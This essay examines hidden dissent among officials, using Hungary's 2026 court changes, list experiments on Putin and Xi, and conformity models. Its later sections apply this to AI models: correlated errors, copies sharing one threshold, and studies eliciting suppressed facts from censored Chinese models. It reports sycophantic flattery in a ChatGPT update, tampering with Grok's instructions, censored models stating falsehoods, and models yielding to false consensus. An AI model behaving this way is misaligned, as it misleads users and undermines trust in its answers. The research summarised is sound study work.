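Strategic defection would explain the withdrawals too. The judges acted two months after Tisza had won the power to remove them. Magyar had told Polt and Sulyok that they had to go regardless of what they did, so they had little to gain by pleasing him. He had not named the seven, who still had posts to protect. Dissenting opinions by the seven against Orbán's important laws, written before April, would be better evidence of conviction.

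Parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, as Spike (2026) reported in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*. The amendment ended President Sulyok's term and restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. Sulyok signed it but protested that the presidency was now subservient to the executive and no longer served as a check, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026). His successor is András Baka, whom Orbán's government had removed as head of the Supreme Court in 2011.

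In August the Constitutional Court rejected Fidesz's challenges to the amendment, even though the amendment meant the court would lose its president and three other members. According to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the court reasoned that Fidesz was in substance asking it to review the content of an amendment, which it has no power to do. A judge loyal to Fidesz who took that limit seriously would have ruled the same way, so the decision is weak evidence that any judge had turned against the party.

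Polt and the three others left on 1 September, as Kovács (2026) reported in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*. A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, had already left because the amendment also excluded people who had served too long in parliament to stand again. Two weeks later, parliament elected five Tisza nominees by 137 votes to 6, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026). The new judges include a professor of constitutional law, two senior judges and the legal director of the anti-corruption group Transparency International in Hungary.

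### Whether the cure repeats the disease

The government argued that it was undoing a rule change Fidesz had made to protect its own appointees. Constitutional judges had to retire at 70 until 2013, when Fidesz's majority abolished the limit, including for judges already in office. According to the amendment's official justification, reproduced in Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026), the hidden reason for abolishing it was that several judges chosen by one side would otherwise have had to leave before their terms ended.

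The Hungarian Helsinki Committee argues more generally that countries protect judges and senior officials from dismissal so that they can stand up to the government. Keeping officials who have used that protection to serve the government instead defeats its purpose. They may also obstruct reforms. In Poland, which began a similar restoration in 2023, resistance from the president held up reforms that the government had promised in return for EU money. Hungary had €16 billion in frozen EU funds to recover and had to meet some of the conditions by the end of August.

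The risk of obstruction is a stronger reason to remove constitutional judges than to remove the president. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* explains that a Hungarian president can send a bill back once or refer it to the Constitutional Court, but has to accept it if parliament passes it again. The court can annul laws. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* makes a similar distinction and suggests that removing a president may be easier to justify where presidents have stronger vetoes, as in Poland.

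Critics object that Magyar is using Orbán's methods. Both men used a two-thirds majority to change the constitution, remove people who stood in their way and replace them with their own nominees. Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up*, adds that Magyar could have waited for the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which might well have approved Sulyok's removal as a justified exception. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised the government for giving the public only five days to comment. According to The European Conservative's *Hungary*, Polt argued that judges should not lose their posts because of their rulings or a change of majority. He had an interest in saying so, but the Venice Commission had made much the same point about Poland, warning that if a new majority could replace an entire constitutional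 court, judges would face the same threat every time a party won enough seats to change the constitution.

Supporters reply that the amendment also limits the people who passed it. Among their examples, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026), are that the Constitutional Court can again choose its own president and review budget and tax laws without the old restrictions, and that judges have more say in appointing the leaders of the judiciary. Hartwich, too, credits Magyar with limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, something Orbán never did.

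These limits distinguish the Seventeenth Amendment from a simple purge, but they don't make the new judges independent. One party nominated all five, and its supporters in parliament elected them. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee had warned in June that choosing successors under the old rules could lead to a new decline. If the five turn out to be as loyal to Tisza as their predecessors were to Fidesz, the court will agree with a different government but be no better a check on it. The best evidence of their independence will be how they rule in cases Tisza badly wants to win.

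### When there is little to release

Argentina's governments also chose their own judges, yet those judges turned and most of Hungary's office-holders did not. Job security may explain part of the difference, because secure tenure lets an independent judge defy the government but also lets a loyal one stay loyal after the government falls. Argentine justices expected the next government to remove them, so they had reason to court it in advance. Polt's term ran until 2037, and only a two-thirds majority could change the rules to shorten it, so he could expect to keep his post even if Fidesz narrowly lost. Once Tisza had won by enough to remove him, Magyar was demanding his resignation whatever he did.

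Sulyok and the others may have stayed in office to protect their salaries, pensions and reputations rather than because they believed in Orbán. But after 12 April, an official who had been hiding objections to Orbán's rule could have voiced them at much less risk. Sulyok instead offered to cooperate with the new government. Whether these officials believed in Orbán or would have served any government, there seems to have been little hidden dissent among them for the election to bring out.

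A court with some hidden dissenters may keep siding with the ruler even after they speak out. Suppose ten of a court's 15 judges sincerely support the ruler and five only pretend to. When the five are no longer afraid and speak out, the ruler still wins by ten votes to five, and will keep winning until someone replaces at least three of the ten. Hungary's seven judges could stop a hearing because the court needed ten present, but they could not have outvoted the other eight.

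Agreement among human checks is therefore only partly reversible. A cascade can expose people who were only pretending to agree, and strategic defection can add those who want to be on the winning side, but committed loyalists remain until somebody replaces them. The opposition may not have the power to do that. If Tisza had won 130 seats instead of 141, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but he would have lacked the votes to amend the constitution, and Polt could have remained head of the Constitutional Court.

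## How much dissent is hidden, and how long it lasts

Hungary's election brought out little hidden dissent. Anyone counting on such dissent would want to know beforehand how much exists. Asking people directly is of limited use, because someone frightened enough to lie in public may also lie to an interviewer. Survey researchers have therefore looked for questions that let people reveal an opinion without admitting to it.

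### How a list experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know how many people think the president should resign. They randomly split 1,000 people into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The second group sees the same four plus "The president should resign". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the extra 0.3 comes from the added statement, so about 30% of people agree with it. If only 10% say they agree when asked directly, about 20% are hiding that view.

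Researchers call this a list experiment. It protects people because the interviewer hears only a number and can't tell which statements they agree with. Anyone who agrees with all five statements or with none still gives away their view. Researchers try to make this rare by choosing the harmless statements so that few people agree with all of them or none of them.

The estimates are noisy because people also differ in how many of the harmless statements they agree with. If the standard deviation of their answers is one statement, the margin of error with 500 people in each group is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 18% to 42%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. On a court of 18 judges, with nine in each group, the margin would be more than 90 points. A list experiment can therefore measure opinion in a country, or perhaps in a large police force,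 but not on a single court.

People also tend to miss items on longer lists, an error known as artificial deflation. If a tenth of the second group each overlook one statement they agree with, the average falls from 2.2 to 2.1 and the estimate from 30% to 20%, so the survey misses half of the hidden dissent. If the sensitive statement expresses support for the president, the same error makes the president look less popular, and researchers may find hidden dissent that doesn't exist.

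### Putin's popularity, and Castro's

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin’s popularity real*, used list experiments in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%. Their follow-up, *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), gives the figures behind that estimate. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw the same list with Putin added said they supported 1.92. The difference implies 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when people were asked directly. With about 1,600 respondents, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

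When they repeated the exercise in late 2020 and 2021, the gap had widened. Between 63% and 69% of Russians said they supported Putin, but the lists implied support of only 40% to 54%. The government had become more repressive in the meantime, so more people might well have been hiding their opposition. The security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the authorities arrested him when he came home.

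But Frye and colleagues had also run lists about Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader. Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him, so any gap for Castro would probably come from the method.

| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, by list | Castro, asked directly | Castro, by list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 86–88% | 79–81% | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% | 56% | 34% |
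| June 2022, lists of leaders | 84% | 63% | 54% | 40% |
| June 2022, lists of statements | 84% | 55% | 54% | 23% |

In March 2021 the lists understated Castro's support by 22 points, about as much as they lowered Putin's. In 2022 the lists of statements lowered Castro's support by slightly more than Putin's. Anyone who attributes the gap for Putin to fear would also have to believe that Russians were pretending to like Castro, and that they had started doing so since 2015. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, though they can't rule out some concealment.

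The results for Navalny leave more room for hidden dissent. In early 2021, about 20% of Russians said they supported him, and three lists gave 15%, 21% and 23%. These similar results suggest no concealment, unless the lists missed some of his supporters too. For three politically harmless figures that year, the lists gave results 36% to 40% below the direct answers. Correcting Navalny's results by the same proportion would put his support at roughly 24% to 37%. This calculation is rough, since the original estimates have margins of error of seven to ten points, but it shows that a counting error can hide real dissent as well as make it appear where there is none.

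### Support for the war in Ukraine

*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians in April 2022, less than six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, through an online platform that pays people for small tasks. When asked directly, 68% said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. The list experiment put support at 53%.

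A 15-point gap is smaller than the gap for Castro in 2021, so it isn't strong evidence of concealment by itself. The differences between groups are stronger evidence. Among people who described themselves as willing to take risks, the two methods gave similar results. Among cautious people, 66% expressed support when asked directly, but only 46% did under the list method. Miscounting should affect both groups, unless cautious people also count less carefully.

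Some of the concealment may have had little to do with punishment. In a further survey, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list method showed no more support among them than among other people. Chapkovski and Schaub think some respondents gave the answer they thought was socially acceptable. Those people might change their answer if they learned that many others disagreed, even if the penalties for dissent stayed the same.

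The respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general. Weighting the results by age, sex and education raised support for the war to 71% when people were asked directly and 61% in the list experiment. So a majority of the sample supported the war even when the method hid their individual answers, and those who secretly opposed it did not necessarily want Putin gone.

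### Fear in China

The gaps were larger in two online surveys in China, each of about 2,000 people, in June and November 2020. In June, 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list method put support between 65% and 70%. The surveys had no harmless comparison like Castro, whose support the Russian lists understated by 31 points, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects hidden dissent.

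The same surveys contain better evidence of concealment. Only 8% of the people who said they would not protest against the government gave fear of the consequences as their reason. Nearly 40% of all respondents were staying away from protests out of fear, according to the list method. Respondents who overlook items on the list lower the estimate, so they can't explain the higher figure. Random answers could raise it, because they push the result towards 50%, but about three-quarters of respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the whole difference.

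Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing*, studied concealment without lists. On the evening of 25 September 2006, Chinese television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular leader in Shanghai, and was investigating him for corruption. Foreign media mostly described the dismissal as part of a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey happened to be working in the city, and they questioned 119 people before the announcement and 281 after it. Jiang and Yang compared how answers changed in Shanghai with how they changed elsewhere in China over the same weeks.

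After the announcement, people in Shanghai were more likely to agree with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong". They also said they were less happy, and more of them thought that courts always side with the government in major cases. Jiang and Yang combined three politically sensitive questions into a measure of expressed support and three less sensitive ones into a measure of actual support. Expressed support rose by as much as 0.35 standard deviations, while actual support fell by 0.5 to 0.6.

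After the purge, but not before it, people expressed more support to older interviewers, which also makes it hard to explain the rise as sincere. Respondents could more easily mistake an older interviewer than a student for a government agent. The measure of actual support is weaker, because someone could be sad to lose a well-liked local leader and still support the party that removed him.

The wealthy, people with a college education and daily internet users hid their views the most, followed by public-sector employees. On the less sensitive questions, private-sector employees reacted to the purge at least as badly as public-sector employees, but they did not express more support for the government. Jiang and Yang attribute the difference to public employees' dependence on the state for their careers.

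This is some evidence that officials have private reservations, but public-sector employees are a much broader group than judges or police commanders. An employee who flatters the government in a survey may also still carry out its orders. For small groups such as judges, researchers have to rely on confidential interviews, like those Human Rights Watch held with Ukrainian journalists in 2002. These interviews can show why people comply, but not how many of their colleagues feel the same way.

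### Whether unspoken views survive

A survey can count hidden opinions only at the time it is taken, and Kuran has argued that these opinions may not last, because private knowledge decays if people misrepresent their views for long enough. In a court where nobody has criticised the government for twenty years, the oldest judges may remember why they once objected to detention without trial, but the younger ones have never heard a colleague make the argument. Once the older judges retire, the court may be silent because nobody on it has any objection.

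East Germany is evidence against a strong version of this argument. Young people who had grown up entirely under communism were becoming more alienated by 1988, after almost four decades of official propaganda. But many East Germans could watch West German television, which exposed them to opposing views. People in a more isolated country might have found it harder to form or keep such views.

East Germany also provides evidence of the long-term effects of surveillance. In the 1980s about 1% of East Germans were unofficial Stasi informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates the effects after reunification by comparing counties on either side of district borders. The Stasi's district offices chose their own surveillance strategies, while almost all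 other policy came from Berlin, so people on the two sides had lived under much the same government but with different numbers of informers. A simple comparison of places with more and fewer informers would mislead if the Stasi had recruited more of them in places that were already unusual.

Trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower where the density of informers was higher by one standard deviation, which is a little more than a third of the average density. People there were also less interested and engaged in politics, less inclined to vote, and earned €84 a month less. The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also reports a lasting loss of trust in other people and in institutions.

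These findings are better evidence of damaged trust than of lost opinions. Someone who suspects the neighbours of informing can still detest the government, but will probably want to see more people protest before joining in. The lower interest in politics is closer to what Kuran described, because a person who pays no attention to public affairs has fewer objections to hide. We can't tell from surveys taken after reunification whether these people had lost their views or had never formed any.

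### How asking questions becomes suspicious

*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models how a group can stop forming views of its own. The group's routine usually works, but with probability *p* the group faces a new situation in which the routine fails. Only people who have kept up the habit of checking the routine can tell what to do instead. They keep it up by asking questions while everything still seems fine, as when an official asks for the legal basis of each order.

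Colleagues see the question but not the reason for it. It may come from a conscientious official or from someone hostile to the whole organisation. Let *J* be the share of the group that keeps up the habit, and let *ν* be the rate at which real opponents ask similar questions. The chance that a given question came from an opponent is then

ν / (ν + J)

In Galindo-Silva's worked example, *ν* is about 0.25. If 74% of the group keep up the habit, a question has a 25% chance of coming from an opponent. If only 2% do, the chance is 92%. Colleagues withdraw cooperation from people they suspect, so someone who asks the same question loses far more cooperation in the second group. Their suspicion is reasonable, because most questions in that group do come from opponents.

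A person keeps up the habit if its personal cost is no higher than

pΩ − (1 − p)(γ + φs)

Here *Ω* is the value of being able to act on one's own judgment when the routine fails, and *γ* is the effort wasted on checking when it works. *φ* is the chance that others notice the questioning, and *s* is the standing a person loses if they do. As more people ask questions, *s* falls and still more people find questioning worthwhile. When the routine fails 10% of the time, the same group can settle with 74% of its members keeping up the habit of questioning or with 2%, even if nobody prefers obedience. Galindo-Silva calls this a conformity trap.

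### What protecting dissenters releases

In the trap, 2.07% of the group have kept up their judgment. When the routine fails, 1.21% of the group act on that judgment and 0.85% stay silent because of how colleagues would react. If a new rule removes that threat, the silent ones act at once, and open dissent rises from 1.2% to nearly 2.1%. Fear had been silencing two-fifths of the people with a view of their own, but protection changes what less than 1% of the group does, because the other 98% have no view of their own to disclose.

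Rebuilding the habit takes longer because most people don't reconsider it often. In the example, 5% of the group either leave and are succeeded by newcomers or get a chance to change their ways in each period. A temporary programme of training or encouragement can reach only those people. Even if it persuades every one of them, the share with independent judgment can't rise faster than this:

| Periods of support | Highest possible share with independent judgment | Prospects once support ends |
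|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | No recovery |
| 1 | 7.0% | No recovery |
| 2 | 11.6% | No recovery |
| 3 | 16.0% | Recovery possible if people expect it |
| 4 | 20.2% | Recovery assured |

After three periods, expectations matter because people who start questioning will keep the habit for some time, and they expect to suffer less for it if they think questioning will become normal. After four periods, enough people are asking questions for the habit to spread whatever anyone expects. But at this rate of turnover, the recovery from 2% to 74% would still take at least 27 periods, even if everyone who could change did. A ministry that replaces a twentieth of its staff each year would need at least 27 years, and a ruler could prevent the recovery altogether by filling the vacancies with loyalists.

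Protected dissenters may also have poor judgment. Galindo-Silva assumes that people get better at recognising a failed routine when their group regularly acts on independent judgment. In the trap, those who depart from the routine are right 35% of the time, but they would need to be right 57% of the time for departing to do more good than harm. In the questioning group, they are right 84% of the time. Protecting dissenters in the trap therefore makes decisions worse at first. The assumption may be too pessimistic for judges, who can still read a statute after years of approving whatever the government sends them, but it is plausible for skills such as investigative reporting.

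While the routine works, an organisation in the trap produces about 5% more than one where people ask questions, because its members spend less effort on checking. It can therefore look healthier, and its weakness shows only when the routine fails. A minister who compared two departments by their results in an ordinary year might reward the one that had lost the ability to object.

These numbers come from a constructed example. With its other settings unchanged, both outcomes are possible only if the routine fails between about 7% and 14% of the time. Galindo-Silva also limits the political version to societies where formal coercion has ended and people know little about one another's past conduct, so it doesn't cover a secret police that keeps files on named judges. It may apply better to the years after a dictatorship, when people are free to speak but still treat anyone who asks questions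 as a troublemaker.

The trap also depends on others being able to see when someone questions the routine. If people could check it in private just as easily, the example would have only one outcome, with 84% keeping up the habit. A judge who can study the case file alone may therefore keep an independent view for years without anyone noticing. An official who has to ask another department for the documents can't check them as discreetly and is more likely to give up.

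From the outside, a group that has lost its judgment looks the same as one that is hiding it. Based on Galindo-Silva's model, we might tell them apart by watching what happens when a government protects dissenters. If objections jump immediately, people were holding them back, but if objections increase only as new staff arrive, the old staff probably had few to voice. If the group is large enough, a good list experiment could give some of the same information before the protections begin.

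### Conforming as a habit

People may also keep hiding their views after the danger passes. Zulfiqar (2026), in *Addicted to Conforming*, models preference falsification as a habit. In this model, each time people misrepresent their opinion, doing it again becomes psychologically easier, and they become attached to keeping up the persona they have created.

Suppose an official who praises a policy they dislike loses 10 units of self-respect the first time, but only 2 after years of practice. If the penalty for objecting is 20 units, both a newcomer and a veteran will praise the policy. If the penalty drops to 5, the newcomer will object, because praising the policy now does them more harm than objecting. The veteran dislikes the policy just as much but will keep praising it unless the penalty falls below 2.

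The habit can also break abruptly. In Zulfiqar's model, conformity collapses once a large enough shock pushes the accumulated habit below a critical level. Zulfiqar applies the model both to the revolutions of 1989 and to Egypt, where authoritarian values persisted after the Arab Spring. Because the model can fit both sudden collapse and long persistence, neither case is a demanding enough test of it. One such test would compare newcomers and veterans who hold the same private views, to see whether the newcomers speak first once it becomes safer to object.

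Such a test could also help to tell habit apart from the loss of judgment that Galindo-Silva describes. Both would keep veterans quiet after the danger had passed, but those who conform out of habit would still reveal their objections in a secret ballot, and a strong enough shock might lead them to speak openly. Veterans who had stopped forming views would have no objections to reveal in either case.

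## Copies of one AI model, and what they know but do not say

Suppose a court, a newspaper and a ministry all ask the same AI model whether a detention order is lawful. If the model misses a flaw in the order, all three may miss it too, like the three courts that relied on one faulty forensic laboratory. Copies of a model have the same weights, so asking a second copy is more like having the same laboratory repeat its test than using a different one.

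The three institutions could each choose a model from a different company, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much this would help.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

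Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. The errors of more accurate models also overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. Developers train their models on largely the same text and in similar ways, which probably explains much of this overlap, but Kim and colleagues did not measure its cause.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap, with models that got a question wrong picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the majority outvoted a correct model on about one question in seven.

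Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey research to work out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For nine models from seven families, *φ* was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent opinions, but Kohli estimated this from pooled labels, so the comparison is approximate.

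When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent opinions. The overlap extends beyond questions about language. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, which makes three models worth little more than one.

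When only one check needs to work, the system fails only if every check fails at once, and correlations between pairs of models can understate how often this happens. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

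Kim and colleagues simulated the consequences for job applicants. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would have agreed about them too. But if one model underrated an applicant, the other nineteen firms might have underrated them as well.

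There is some evidence on the other side. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer every time. A second model, from another company, repeated the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of those questions. The study used older models and free-form answers, which leave more ways to be wrong than a short list of options. Still, the result suggests that a second model can catch some of the first one's most persistent errors.

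That second model is hard to choose by brand. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested its prediction that a checker from Google's Gemma family would share fewer errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family than another Qwen model would, and found that it did not. A second stage of checking helped most when it paired a model that tended not to commit to an answer with a more decisive one, regardless of family.

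### Ten copies with one threshold

Kuran's chain of ten people depends on the differences between them. If they were replaced with ten copies of one model, each of which objects only once 20% of the group is objecting, no copy would object first and open opposition would stay at zero. The threshold describes only how the copies behave and doesn't imply that they are afraid.

In Kuran's example, lowering one person's threshold from 20 to 10 was enough to bring opposition to 90%. Lowering all ten copies' thresholds to 10 would have no effect, because none of them is objecting yet. If their shared threshold falls to zero, however, all ten object at once without needing to see one another do so, which brings opposition to 100%.

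People who work alongside the copies could also trigger dissent among them. Suppose two officials who object whatever anyone else does join the ten copies. They make up 17% of the group of twelve, and no copy sides with them. If a third such official joins, the officials make up 23% of thirteen, and all ten copies side with them. In a group of people, the third official's objection might have brought in one or two others. If the copies' shared threshold had been slightly higher, none of them would have sided with the three officials.

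The copies would be much easier for a ruler to predict than people would be. Nobody could measure the thresholds of Kuran's ten people in advance, but anyone with access to the model can test one copy on a thousand imaginary orders and see which ones it objects to. The other nine copies would respond in much the same way, so a ruler could discover an inconvenient objection in private and have it removed before the model went into use.

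### Where copies differ

Real copies do not always act alike, because they receive different information. A newspaper's copy may receive a leaked memo that the court's copy does not. ChatGPT can also use what a user said in earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a study that measured how this affects political answers. In it, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, with its memory on and off.

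Differences in information can give copies of one model the range of thresholds that a chain of objections needs. The copy with the memo might object unprompted, a copy with a suspicious case file might object after seeing one other objection, and copies with weaker evidence might object only after seeing several. But the chain can continue only if copies see one another's objections, and copies in separate institutions usually see only what people there show them. Experiments on groups of AI agents test what happens when the agents see one another's answers.

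Copies also vary because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose each of the ten copies has a 5% chance of objecting on its own in a given case. The chance that at least two object is about 9%, and two are enough to bring in the other eight. Randomness could therefore start a chain of objections that a shared threshold of 20 would otherwise prevent.

This works only if the model sometimes gives the dissenting answer. Tan and colleagues sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and some errors appeared in all 15. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many consistent ones. If every copy always upholds an unlawful order, a thousand copies are no more likely than ten to produce an objection.

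Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two wrong answers to the same question from the same Qwen3 model matched 59% to 77% of the time on multiple-choice tests and 10% to 59% of the time on open-ended maths. The models made fewer errors with step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off, but in all ten comparisons their errors matched more often. An institution that asks a model the same question several times will get better answers overall with reasoning on, but when the model is wrong, its answers are less likely to differ and reveal the error.

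### Who can change the answer

Journalists at Ukraine's UT-1 ended their agreement themselves. But copies of a model stop agreeing on a wrong answer mainly when the developer retrains the model, the operator rewrites its instructions, or the institution gives it new evidence or switches to another model.

Some of these changes are very quick. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of its expert human testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company released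 it anyway because users in a trial liked it.

Hungary's new government, by comparison, needed five months and a constitutional amendment to replace five judges. An institution whose AI model has gone wrong could recover much faster than a court full of loyalists, if whoever controls the model wants it to. But an honest model can go wrong just as fast, and someone who isn't in charge can cause it. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then produced responses about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change.

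The US government may have silenced its own AI chatbot, which President Donald Trump launched at America.gov on 29 September 2026. When users asked about fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot answered that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. When users asked again a day later, it declined to answer, saying that it did not comment on politics or analyse earlier elections. It still contradicted Trump's claims about inflation.

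The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings, but the headline of Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) says the White House made the chatbot stop. Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) reports that some users got answers while others got refusals. If officials did change the settings, they did not have to frighten, persuade or dismiss anyone, as they would have had to do with each human employee who knew the answer and was willing to give it.

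An institution can protect itself by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. A court that did so could keep its copy unchanged whatever the developer or the government did to other copies. It would also keep the model's errors until its own staff noticed them.

### Whether models disagree beneath the surface

Frightened judges who agree in public may privately disagree. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 models with downloadable weights to find out whether models that give the same wrong answer differ internally. They gave pairs of models simple claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", recorded each model's verdict, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the claim was true.

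Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, but 9.1% according to the probes. Gorbett and colleagues found that this whole difference came from the probes being more accurate, not from hidden disagreement. The probes' errors were about as correlated as the written answers' errors (0.28 and 0.25). So models that shared a wrong answer usually also had the same mistake in their internal activity.

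They also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two probes each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. That rises to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36, the average for one type of probe on models from the same family, and to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26, the average across families. The measured rates were even closer, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

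Shared errors leave a weak signal. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to tell claims that both models had wrongly accepted from claims they had rightly accepted. Given one of each, it ranked the false claim as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of material and 64% to 66% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would give 50% in either case. An investigator can use this signal, but it does not make either model withdraw its answer.

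### What censored models know

A model can also give a false answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political subjects freely, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about 12 such subjects. The models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods, but occasionally answered the same question correctly.

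The researchers deliberately chose questions that one of the models answered badly, so the results do not show how often it misleads ordinary users. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored American model and checked by another. They then tried to get more of those facts out of the two models they were testing by questioning and retraining them in various ways.

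The smaller model mentioned 26% of the facts across ten ordinary answers to each question. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it mentioned 73%. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have had them already. For three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, the researchers left the weights unchanged and changed only how they presented the questions. The models became much more accurate and refused less. No method eliminated all falsehoods.

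Some of the most successful methods had little to do with honesty. The models became more truthful even after the researchers just showed them ordinary conversations or trained them on everyday requests. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that this disrupted the models' ability to withhold information. The censorship seems to have been a fairly narrow habit that almost any departure from the usual situation could weaken.

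The censored models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, it classified the answer as true or false almost as well as the uncensored American model did. Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate worked less well. The larger model admitted to many of its falsehoods but also to errors it hadn't made, and the smaller one called its answers inaccurate more often when they were true than when they were false. Asking a model whether it is hiding something is therefore a poor test, as it is with officials who are afraid to tell the truth.

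In one respect these models meet the definition of reversible correlation, because they hold information that contradicts their usual answers and people can bring it out without retraining or replacing them. A journalist who knew how to question such a model could get facts from it that its developer had tried to suppress. But this only works for facts the model has learned, just as a judge can only be hiding an argument he has heard. If a developer removed every mention of a massacre from the training text, no one could learn about it by questioning the model.

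### A premise that nobody mentions

Censored models suppress facts because of their training. A model can also abandon a correct answer when others contradict it during a conversation. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether any trace of the original answer remains inside a model that has given in.

They used questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to connect the church with Spain and then Spain with Madrid. The model first answered alone. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain. (The example shows the design, but three of the four models never gave in about capitals, only on other questions, such as those about people's birthplaces or universities.)

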